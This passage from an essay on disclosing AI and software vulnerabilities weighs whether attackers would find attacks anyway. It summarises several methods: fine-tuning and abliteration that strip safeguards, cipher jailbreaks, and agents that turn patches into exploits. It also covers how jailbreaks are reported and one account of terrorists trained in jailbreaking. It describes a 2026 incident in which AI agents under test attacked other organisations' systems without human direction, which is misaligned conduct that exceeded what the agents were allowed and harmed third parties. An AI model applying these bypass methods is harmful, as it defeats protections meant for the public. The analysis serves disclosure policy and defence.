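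Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others. A company can, for instance, require a second check before it makes a large payment. But each organisation has to make such changes for itself, and families have no security department to make them. A 90-day delay makes sense when one company can fix a flaw for everyone, but much less sense when millions of people would have to change their habits. A researcher considering a delay for this kind of demonstration should ask who would use the time and what they would do with it.

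### How fixability and difficulty combine

Fixability decides whether waiting has a purpose, while difficulty affects how long a secret is likely to last.

| | Cheap to discover | Costly to discover |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can fix it** | Tell them and agree on a short delay, because others may soon find it (partial model theft) | Tell them and allow time for a thorough fix (the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw) |
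| **Nobody can fix it** | Publish at once if people can act on the warning (Glaze); otherwise keep the method quiet (Berkeley) | Publish if nobody relies on the system yet (HAWK); otherwise warn people without giving the method (a new way to strip safeguards from a dangerous open-weight model) |

Even a flaw that was hard to find may not stay secret while it is being fixed, because the fix can reveal it. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes a recent case in Linux, an operating system whose code is public. Hyunwoo Kim submitted a fix and told only a closed group of security engineers why it mattered. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its purpose, and announced the flaw publicly, which ended the agreed secrecy.

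A wrong guess about difficulty does more damage when nobody can fix the flaw. If a researcher publishes a fixable flaw too early, the extra harm largely stops once the fix reaches users. If the flaw can't be fixed, attackers can keep using the method for as long as the vulnerable system or data exists. The ease argument therefore needs the strongest evidence when there is no fix and the people at risk can't avoid the danger.

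## Would attackers have built it anyway?

The ease argument holds only if *q*, the probability that attackers would discover an attack without the publication, is high. The examples so far have used invented values for *q* because nobody can observe the attacks that criminals discover and keep secret. The available evidence is indirect, and shows how often separate teams discover the same attack and how much information someone needs to reconstruct an attack they have only heard about.

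### Researchers who discover the same attack

In October 2023, three groups reported that a little further training removes a language model's safeguards. Yang, Wang and colleagues used a very small set of examples in *Shadow Alignment*. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid retraining service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Lermen's team published *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* on the same day as a companion post from the same research programme.

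One reader of Lermen's post replied that they had found the same weakness during a safety project. Another had confirmed it in their own work but kept quiet because they had no solution. More people had therefore discovered the attack than the published papers show, which supports the ease argument.

But the discoveries were not fully independent. Meta had released Llama 2 that July, so everyone had recently received the same model to experiment on. Lermen also said that a public remark by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky partly inspired him. People who share a model, techniques and a topic of conversation will often reach the same result within weeks, but this is weak evidence about people who share none of them.

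Everyone in this group also knew how to train language models and was interested in how safeguards fail, while a fraudster may have neither the skill nor the interest. A researcher can publish a new attack even if nobody could profit from it, but a criminal can stop looking after finding one method that works. Rediscovery by researchers is therefore weak evidence that criminals would have found the same attack.

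The uncensored versions of Llama 2 that Lermen's team found online are better evidence, because other people had built them to be used. Most of their makers had started from the version of Llama 2 without safety training, which Meta also released, and trained it on examples that contained no refusals, so they had no safeguards to remove. Anyone who wanted a model without safeguards could get one this way without discovering the attack. Researchers who say that attackers would have built something anyway are more likely to be right about the result than about the method.

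Carlini thought someone else was bound to discover his attack on OpenAI's models, and he feared that the next person might keep it secret and exploit it. Another team did discover it and published a week later. Because that team also made the attack public, its discovery did not show that a malicious person was likely to find it.

### How often two parties find the same software flaw

Computer security researchers have estimated how often people rediscover software flaws. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that other people find about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), an overview of how AI has changed the search for software flaws, still cites that figure. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in *Taking Stock* that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least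 two discoverers within a year.

The estimates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Ablon and Bogart started with a private collection of exploits and checked how many of the underlying flaws had later become public, so they could not count a second finder who also kept the flaw secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports in the bug records of widely used software such as Chrome and Android. Many people search that software, some of them for cash rewards, so two people find the same flaw more often. The owners of a secret collection have reason to prefer flaws they expect nobody else to find.

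If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is 5.7% a year, it is about 1.5% over a 90-day delay. But Herr and colleagues found that second discoveries tend to come soon after the first, and about 20% of the Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days.

Both figures are far below the values near 1 that the ease argument assumes. But most of these flaws were hard to find, and more people would probably find an attack that a student can build in a weekend. The estimates are still a useful check on the feeling that somebody else is sure to publish next month.

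People find a flaw much more easily once they know it exists. *php2shell* (2026), the security firm Calif's account of two flaws in the programming language PHP, describes an early example. In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser announced a remotely exploitable flaw in PHP but withheld his exploit because he considered the flaw too serious. Core and Immunity, two companies that sold exploits, now knew what to look for and eventually built their own without his code, though they did not make them public either.

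### AI-assisted teams in 2026

Telling a software maker about a flaw first and publishing 90 days later makes sense only if someone else is unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues report several signs that a second discovery is becoming more likely. The public register of software flaws listed 2.6 times as many separate finders in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

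The two PHP flaws are the best-documented recent collision. By some estimates, PHP runs more than 70% of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had been known since a security audit in 2024. PHP's developers could not agree on a fix, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how Calif then developed working exploits with the help of AI. Calif reported the flaws on 11 August 2026. OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws during their own audits.

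It is unclear how many of these discoveries were independent. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that Calif was working within an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models, and that OpenAI and Wiz only verified the flaws later, which doesn't count as discovering them. Several of the teams may also have used the same models on the same code, and the 2024 audit had already pointed to one of the flaws. The case shows that AI-assisted teams searching the same software can find the same flaws within weeks of each other, but it can't be used to estimate how often attackers without these models would find them.

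Someone outside the group may have known about the flaws before the fix came out on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October. The PHP Foundation, which maintains PHP, says rumours appeared on social media two days later. The attempts could have come from an independent discovery or a private leak, and they may not have succeeded. The foundation examined several supposed exploits that circulated the night before the release and found none that worked.

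AISLE, a company whose AI system looks for software flaws, ran a more controlled test. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that AISLE's system had already found in eight projects. The models received the source code and the names of the one to seven files to examine, but no description of the flaw. Each model made four attempts. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model identified the same code, cause, conditions and consequences.

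The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and all the models together found 85. When the models first prepared a short security briefing on the code, every model found the same 21 flaws, and none found 11 others. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP code, while nine of the 11 were in C, an older language used for much of the internet's basic software. An average rediscovery rate doesn't show this difference between flaws that anyone who looks in the right file can now find and flaws that still need a better model or an expert.

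The result overstates what an attacker could do with no information. Anthropic needed a thousand runs to search OpenBSD, which suggests that knowing which files to examine removes much of the work. AI had also already found all 95 flaws, so the test left out flaws that only people can find.

Two teams that use the same model on the same code should be especially likely to find the same flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) gave models the same small JavaScript programs five times. Of the known flaws that a model found at all, 85% turned up in every run. In the larger programs that Simecek and colleagues used, a single run found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. A researcher who discovers an attack by asking a widely available model an obvious question should therefore assume that other people have had the same answer.

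### From an announcement to a working exploit

An attacker who learns of a flaw from an announcement still has to turn it into an exploit. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well AI could do this. An agent based on GPT-4 was given public descriptions of 15 disclosed flaws and tools for operating the vulnerable software. It exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) with the descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the difference is large enough to show that the agent relied heavily on the descriptions.

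*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 100 websites' worth of vulnerable software. The researchers rebuilt the software one flaw at a time and gave the models increasing amounts of information. A patch here is the code change that fixes the flaw.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
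|---|---|---|
| The public description | 8% | 8% |
| The description and the patch | 13% | 20% |
| The description, the patch and the files it changed | 21% | 34% |
| The relevant functions as well | 38% | 54% |
| Improved prompts, with examples and feedback on failures | 68% | 72% |

The 8% is not directly comparable with the 87% of a year earlier, because the models in this test started with a basic prompt and had to produce an exploit without exploring the software. Most failures came from missing information about the application's layout, which an agent can find by exploring. The last row is therefore a better guide to what an attacker with an agent could do, although that result took the researchers a good deal of skilled work.

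The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is a harder target. The organisers of a large US government competition for AI security systems left it out of their final because it is so complicated. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 100 kernel flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable, and built an agent that received only the patch for each one. The agent could not search the internet. It read the code, wrote a test program, ran it on a virtual computer with the unpatched kernel, and used the result to try again.

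In one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent triggered 56 of the 100 flaws. Repeated attempts raised this to 64. A case took an average of 19 minutes and cost about $4, including the failures. Success rates were also above 50% on flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering published exploits. But Pu and colleagues counted a crash as a success, and taking control of the computer requires considerably more work.

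*Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what an attacker gains from a researcher's code. Its system also starts from a patch for one of 190 JavaScript flaws. It works out what the patch fixes and writes a report on the flaw, then generates exploits and tests them. When they fail, it uses what went wrong to revise its instructions to the model. The full system succeeded on 79.5% of the flaws with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, at about $0.25 a flaw. The researchers compared it with direct prompting and with a simpler variant that revises its instructions but leaves out most of the specialised program analysis.

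| | GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Simpler variant | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| Full system | 58.4% | 79.5% |

With the older model, the full system tripled the success rate, so an attacker without it was at a serious disadvantage. With the newer model, it raised the success rate of direct prompting by less than two percentage points, and the better variant raised it by only about seven. Keeping the system secret would have prevented many exploits from the older model but very few from the newer one.

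The comparison has limits. The flaws belong to five common types, and at least one dates from 2018, so the newer model may have learned about some of them in training. The researchers also supplied a test for whether an exploit worked, which an attacker might have to build. Still, the same pattern should appear wherever better models can do what earlier models needed specialised tools to do.

These four studies measured what attackers could do, but Lbath and colleagues found no sign that attackers have sped up. For flaws that attackers exploited within 90 days of disclosure, the median time until the US government listed them as exploited has been two to five days every year since 2022. The median time for public exploit code to appear rose to five days in 2026, from one or two days between 2020 and 2025. Criminals may not be using these methods much, or the public lists may miss the cases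 where they do.

The PHP flaws also show that having a patch and a good model doesn't guarantee a working exploit. Ten hours after the disclosure, Taylor (2026) counted thousands of supposed exploits online and wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that none worked on a standard installation. Some succeeded only because the model had added another serious weakness to the test server. This is one programmer's first-day assessment on a personal blog, but it suggests that an unskilled attacker with a capable model may end up with an exploit that looks convincing but doesn't work.

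### AI systems that devise attacks on other models

A model improves an exploit by trying it, seeing what happens and trying again. The same approach works for many attacks on AI systems, because an attacker can tell at once whether the target model has answered a forbidden request. Jailbreaks may be easier to reconstruct than kernel exploits, since many are ordinary text and need no special test equipment.

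*Jailbreak Foundry*, the autonomous jailbreaks of Hagendorff and colleagues, and the coding agent in Righetti and colleagues' experiment already point in this direction, but in each case the AI applied or adapted a known approach. Reconstructing the search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 is much easier than inventing it.

AI agents have gone further in software. Lbath and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked other organisations' systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited flaws that nobody had reported. Hugging Face, one of the affected companies, and the evaluator METR both confirmed the incident. The agents attacked computer systems, not another model's safeguards, but they chose their targets and found the flaws without a paper to follow.

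This suggests that *q* differs between attacks. For a new variant of a familiar jailbreak, *q* is probably close to 1, because a model can easily generate and test variants. For an attack that depends on a new idea about how models work, there is much less reason to assume that an attacker's AI would have thought of it. The researcher's own experience may help in estimating *q*. If a model proposed the attack after a short conversation, it will probably propose it to others. If the researcher needed months to think of the attack and the model only wrote the code, the ease of writing the code is weak evidence about *q*.

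### What an announcement discloses and what withholding protects

Withheld code is worth no more to an attacker than the cost of rebuilding it. In the Linux study, dividing the total cost by the number of successes in a single run gives

$402 / 56 ≈ $7.18

per flaw triggered. The same calculation for the full system of Tran and colleagues gives about 31 cents per working exploit. Withholding code that costs so little to replace will deter only people who do not know how to ask for it.

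The agent never triggered 36 of the kernel flaws. Spending more on the same model would probably have achieved little for these, and withholding a working exploit would have protected every unpatched computer from people who depended on that model. An average cost can mislead a researcher because the decision to publish depends on whether current models can rebuild the particular attack. The researcher can test this by asking a current model to build the attack from the text of the planned announcement alone.

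The protection also doesn't last as long. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models match closed models' scores on security tests after about eight months, and other evaluators estimate four to seven. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of building complete browser exploits, GLM 5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If only a restricted model can rebuild an attack today, anyone who can run an open-weight model may be able to do it within a year.

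Announcing a flaw without details now helps attackers more than it used to. Simecek and colleagues in effect measured what happens when an attacker learns only where to look, and found that a cheap model could often do the remaining work. A public fix can reveal just as much. Tran and colleagues examined 26,803 flaws whose patches were public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 97.1% of the patches had appeared before the flaw was officially disclosed, by a median of 18 days. An attacker who watches for such changes can start work while most users still don't know they are at risk. Anthropic keeps a project's name out of its ledger until the agreed delay has passed, which withholds the detail that would be most useful to an attacker's AI.

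This changes the choice between levels of release. In the first invented example, publishing a written description added 15 attackers, and publishing the code as well added another 25. If AI now lets 38 of those 40 people work from the description alone, publishing the description adds 38 attackers and publishing the code adds only two more.

Better models therefore make the ease of building an attack a stronger reason to release code once the method is public, but a weaker reason to describe the method in the first place. For an attack like the one Lermen's team described in 2023, a coding agent could probably now supply the dataset and the exact method that the team withheld.

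## Do attackers or defenders make more use of published attacks?

People who could use a published attack may not do so. Attackers may never try to rebuild it from the description, and a company that could use the description to fix its model may never hear of it. Use after publication is easiest to trace for altered open-weight models, because the people who make them share them openly and researchers can count them. There is much less evidence about crime, and most of it is testimony. Most of what outsiders know about how AI companies handle reports comes from individual researchers describing their own experience.

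### From one finding to thousands of altered models

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals in many chat models depend largely on a single "direction", a pattern in the numbers a model computes while it reads a request. Anyone with a copy of the model can remove this pattern by editing the model's parameters, a procedure hobbyists call abliteration. The model then mostly stops refusing and otherwise behaves much as before. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), the procedure takes a few hundred example prompts and one graphics processor, and it avoids the retraining that earlier methods needed. Lermen used abliteration for his Llama 3 agent in May 2024.

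Removing the refusal direction caught on slowly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Most were compressed copies of other models. Further training produced 1,620, merging existing models produced 744, and removing the refusal direction produced only 548. The makers of 180 of those 548, about a third, are known to have relied on released code, because they named the script they used, and all six scripts named were public.

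The alterations work, though imperfectly. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to a sample of 12 altered models and to the original models. The altered models answered 68% of the requests, compared with 13% for the originals.

Use of the method grew much faster after somebody turned it into a convenient tool. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, counts 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies. In November 2025, a free program reduced the work to a single command. People uploaded 132 models made with it that month, more than half of the month's new originals. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those four and a half months, the number of people who had ever published one rose from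 roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

By then the method and working scripts had been public for about a year and a half. The jump suggests that hundreds of people could use a finished tool but had not managed, or not bothered, to work from the research. A more convenient program would have changed little if everyone who wanted to alter a model had already been able and willing to do it.

The tool doesn't account for the whole rise. It produced about 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held after its release, about 183 of the 338 monthly models came from the tool and 155 from other methods. Output from other methods had therefore grown too, perhaps because better open-weight models gave people more reason to alter them. Some of the tool's users would also have used an older script without it. However, these counts don't measure harm, since a model does harm only if someone misuses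 it.

### What people do with altered models

Download figures are a poor guide to misuse, because one person can download a model many times and a download doesn't show what anyone asked the model to do. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' collection, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that its developer released without safeguards, and most of the others near the top are similar. An altered version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models is more relevant, and it had about 216,000 downloads when *What does abliteration actually cost* appeared. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, puts the total for altered models in the millions, but his company sells AI safety services and so has an interest in the number being large.

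Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models whose makers described them as offering sexual or otherwise explicit role-play, 807 described as offering unrestricted coding and 413 described as offering help with hacking. Some of this demand is legitimate, since security testers and people with medical questions also run into refusals.

Two teams went a step further and looked for software on GitHub that was built around such models.

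| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Applications found | 229 | 1,643 |
| Who classified them | Two security professionals | An AI model, with no human check |
| Judged malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |
| The rest | Mostly benign | "Ambiguous" |

The teams worked at different times and used different definitions, so the share of malicious software has not necessarily grown. All 14 malicious applications that Lin and colleagues counted were for role-play or storytelling, whereas 10a Labs included hacking, fraud and malware tools, along with content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine of its 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators. The applications averaged about seven GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, so most of them probably had few users, though neither team counted victims.

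New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the one-command tool came out. 10a Labs links it to the growth of a registry from which developers can install a ready-packaged model with one command. In their instructions, 43% of the applications mentioned that registry, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The people building applications seem to have lacked models that were easy to install, so making altered models easier to produce may have helped them little.

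### Whether criminals and terrorists rely on research

Some criminals used models without safeguards. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about such models. Twenty advertised applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, whose sellers said it ran on GPT-J. GPT-J is an early open model without safeguards, so its users needed no jailbreak or abliteration. In the other 12 listings, experienced users taught beginners to build their own versions, and some shared scripts. Published research may have reached criminals through these experienced users, but there are too few listings to show how often.

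The most serious account of jailbreaks in use concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Islamic State had reportedly offered training in jailbreaks since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders to get past chatbots' safeguards. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, adds that foreign operatives gave the training on laptops with encryption software.

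According to Juelich's report, quoted in ADF Magazine, AI had helped with planning attacks, fixing weapons and designing explosives, "as users have successfully circumvented some safeguards". Some former members of the ISIS-backed group were open to mass-casualty weapons, but HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the group's use of AI so far as conventional.

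Press accounts differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. If so, they could describe first-hand only the models and safeguards of that time.

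This testimony comes from people who have left an armed group, and outsiders can hardly check it. If it is accurate, it shows that a violent organisation wanted jailbreaks enough to train people in them, and that a jailbreak can reach fighters who would never read a research paper. It doesn't show that the trainers learned their methods from researchers, because handmade jailbreaks were already widespread in 2023 and a trainer could have started with those. AI Frontiers' remark that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks also doesn't show that the methods came from researchers.

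*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the US think tank CSIS, is more sceptical. It predicts that terrorists will mostly use widely available commercial and open tools, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's interviews are compatible with this view, since the group used ordinary chatbots. If this is right, a jailbreak that takes no skill and works on a popular chatbot would be more useful to such a group than a sophisticated attack on a model's parameters.

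Research can also be mistaken for crime. In the summer of 2025, a security firm mistook a research prototype from New York University for real malware. The prototype was AI-based ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Anyone counting AI-based malware at the time could have recorded it as a criminal attack. The episode is not evidence that criminals used the prototype, and a report of newly discovered malware needs evidence of victims or a criminal operator to count as criminal use.

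### Exploit code and attacks on software

Software flaws seem to offer better data, because security companies record both the release of exploit code and the attacks. But simply comparing flaws with and without public code is misleading, because a flaw in popular software attracts both researchers and criminals.

This invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that of 1,000 flaws, 100 are attractive and 900 are dull. Criminals exploit 40% of the attractive flaws and 1% of the dull ones, whether or not code is public. Researchers publish code for 60% of the attractive flaws and 5% of the dull ones.

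| | Flaws with public code | Flaws without public code |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 60 | 40 |
| Dull | 45 | 855 |
| Expected number exploited | 24.45 | 24.55 |
| Share exploited | 23% | 2.7% |

Criminals exploit flaws with public code more than eight times as often as flaws without it, although the code has no effect at all. To measure the code's effect, a study has to compare flaws that were equally attractive to criminals before the release, or follow the same flaw before and after it. The second design can still go wrong, because researchers sometimes publish code after attacks have begun.

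Figures on how quickly attackers act have a similar weakness. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Defenders have little time to respond to such flaws. But the figure covers only flaws that attackers went on to exploit widely, so it doesn't measure the risk from a typical flaw. It also doesn't separate the effect of announcing a flaw from the effect of releasing attack code.

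The medians from Lbath and colleagues suggest that attackers often don't wait for public code, since in 2026 exploited flaws were typically on the US government's list by the time public exploit code appeared. This is only a hint, because the two medians may cover different flaws. The one-command tool for altering models is better evidence about the effect of releasing code, because the count of models covers the months before and after the release. But people may be much slower to take up a tool for breaking into computers, because making an altered model is legal in most places and carries little risk.

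### Fixes that followed, and fixes that didn't

Companies that run their own models or services can act on an attack, and several have. OpenAI blocked the attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and his colleagues showed how to steal part of a model. In both cases the researchers told the companies privately before publishing, and that was enough to prompt the fixes, though the prospect of publication may have sped them up. Publication itself mainly helped other developers and users.

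The refusal direction has a worse record, although researchers did respond to it with new defences. Young cites one training method that cut the attack's success on a small Llama 3 model from 53% to 10%, and others that disguise the direction or spread the refusal more widely through the model's answer. But a published defence only protects people once a developer builds it into a model.

Young therefore tested whether newer open-weight models were harder to alter than their predecessors. He compared five pairs of older and newer models, using the same prompts and search budget for each. After the original kind of method was used to remove refusals, the newer model's refusal rate on harmful requests ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. After a more recent method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. The recent method was run only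 once per model, so the individual figures are uncertain, but they don't show the steady improvement one would expect if developers had widely adopted effective defences.

So far, people removing safeguards from open-weight models have made more visible use of the finding than the developers who build those safeguards. Any defence developers adopt will protect only future releases.

Websites that host altered models have had limited success containing them. Hugging Face mostly acts when users report a model, and Lin and colleagues found that it had flagged only 17% of the models in their collection as unsuitable for some audiences. They sent their findings to six hosting platforms. Two of these, OpenCSG (which hosted 2,473 of the models) and WiseModel (which hosted one), thanked them and promised improvements.

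Removing a model from a host doesn't stop its spread once other people have copied it. One account published 936 compressed models, and both the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of the models stayed in circulation. Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, so hosts could slow the spread more by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing a thousand individual makers.

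### Reporting a jailbreak

A company can fix a jailbreak before publication only if the finder can reach someone who will deal with it. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that several leading models would answer harmful requests written in a cipher that the companies' filters could not decode. The paper also describes what happened when he tried to report this to the companies.

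He wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful reply. He then wrote to Anthropic researchers whose addresses he found on their papers, and one promised to pass his report to the right teams. OpenAI replied within days to a report he sent through its content form, asked for details and forwarded them internally. He reported the problem to Google twice through the Gemini chatbot's reporting function and heard nothing. He published but withheld his code until the companies had fixed the weakness.

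By 5 June the Google model Rivasseau had tested was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model that doesn't let users switch off the reasoning step. Rivasseau had told Anthropic that keeping this step on was the easiest way to stop his attack, and he "would like to believe" that his report played a role. Nobody has confirmed that it did, and he acknowledges that developers were already moving in this direction. Google's model improved even though Google never answered him, so neither silence nor a later improvement proves whether a company acted on a report.

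His difficulties were not unusual. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, write in AI Frontiers that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite procedure for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

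To report a jailbreak that concerns biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be accepted into OpenAI's or Anthropic's reward programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. These agreements stop researchers from publishing too early, but they may also prevent them from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. They also leave each company to judge the severity of its own failures by criteria that outsiders can't see.

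Anthropic runs a more open scheme for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the scheme after the US government reportedly caused access to Claude Fable 5 to be suspended over an alleged jailbreak of this kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why there is an open scheme for hacking jailbreaks but not for weapons jailbreaks. That is plausible, but a company could also reasonably be more secretive about biological weapons jailbreaks because a leak could do more damage.

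They also suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help people sue them later. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive, but it is only a possible explanation for the silence, and it hasn't been documented. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

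Researchers share the blame. Many researchers whose papers Lent and colleagues surveyed justified publication as a way to raise awareness, but none reported coordinated disclosure, even when they had tested OpenAI's models. Only 37% of the papers mentioned that someone might misuse the work. Lent and colleagues looked for explicit statements, so some authors may have notified a company without saying so in the paper. An author who justifies publication by its benefit to defenders should be able to say which defenders heard about the attack and when.

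Defenders may also benefit less when a paper comes without code. Lent and colleagues point out that defenders must then rebuild the attack before they can test their own systems, and criminals may profit from the delay. A researcher can avoid much of this delay by sending the code privately to the developers who need it, if someone at their company will accept it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that companies could make at once:

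- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and exact prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, and let them inform governments and other affected companies.
- Companies should publish the criteria they use to judge how severe a jailbreak is.
- Reporting schemes should stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

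In the longer term they want an independent clearing house to accept reports from anyone, judge their severity by a common standard, tell every affected company at once and coordinate publication. CERT/CC has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though it can achieve little unless the companies respond.

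Both authors work in the field that would benefit from these changes, but their proposals are sensible. The easiest of them, a working address and a prompt reply from a person, would have saved Rivasseau weeks of searching. Criminals would have good reason to try to steal from a clearing house, though, because it would hold working jailbreaks against many companies' models, including some that nobody had yet fixed.

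## Are attacks still easy to build against the best-protected models?

The ease argument dates from a time when researchers could break safeguards quickly, as Zou and colleagues and Lermen's team did in 2023. Since then, a few companies have worked much harder to protect their best hosted models, which users can reach only through the company's own service. Building a jailbreak still takes minutes against some models, but it may now take experts days against others.

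### How testers measure difficulty

| Measure | What a high value shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Specialists had to work for a long time | How long a beginner would take |
| Number of failed attempts | Simple persistence doesn't work | How skilful the attempts were |
| A bounty that nobody has claimed | Nobody who entered could do it for that reward | People who stayed away, or who would rather keep a jailbreak than report it |
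| Cost of an automated search | Trying many known techniques is expensive | Techniques the search leaves out |
| Loss of quality after a bypass | The jailbroken model answers worse than an unprotected one | How hard the bypass was to find, and whether the user could apply the answers |

The first four measure how hard an attack is to find, not how hard it is to use. A search that finds nothing gives only a lower limit on the difficulty of finding one, since the testers might have succeeded with another hour of work.

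### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models released six months apart. For each model, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer requests about biological misuse. This took ten minutes of expert time for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

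The expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public, and seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for the newer model. The newer model was clearly better protected, but the comparison also shows how much time a published attack can save an attacker. If somebody had published the new jailbreak, the next person might have been able to use it within minutes, until the developer blocked it. Novices would have benefited most, because the institute expects that they would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

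Seven hours is still only a working day. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. So at the end of 2025, "any dedicated team", in the words of Zou and colleagues, could still break the best-protected models, though it was no longer something anyone could do.

Difficulty also varied within a single model. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent models.

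In a public attack competition, more capable models were not noticeably harder to break. A model's score on a standard ability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to "effort and investment, not model capability". A researcher therefore can't assume that a jailbreak is hard to find just because the model is new or powerful.

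### Claude Fable 5

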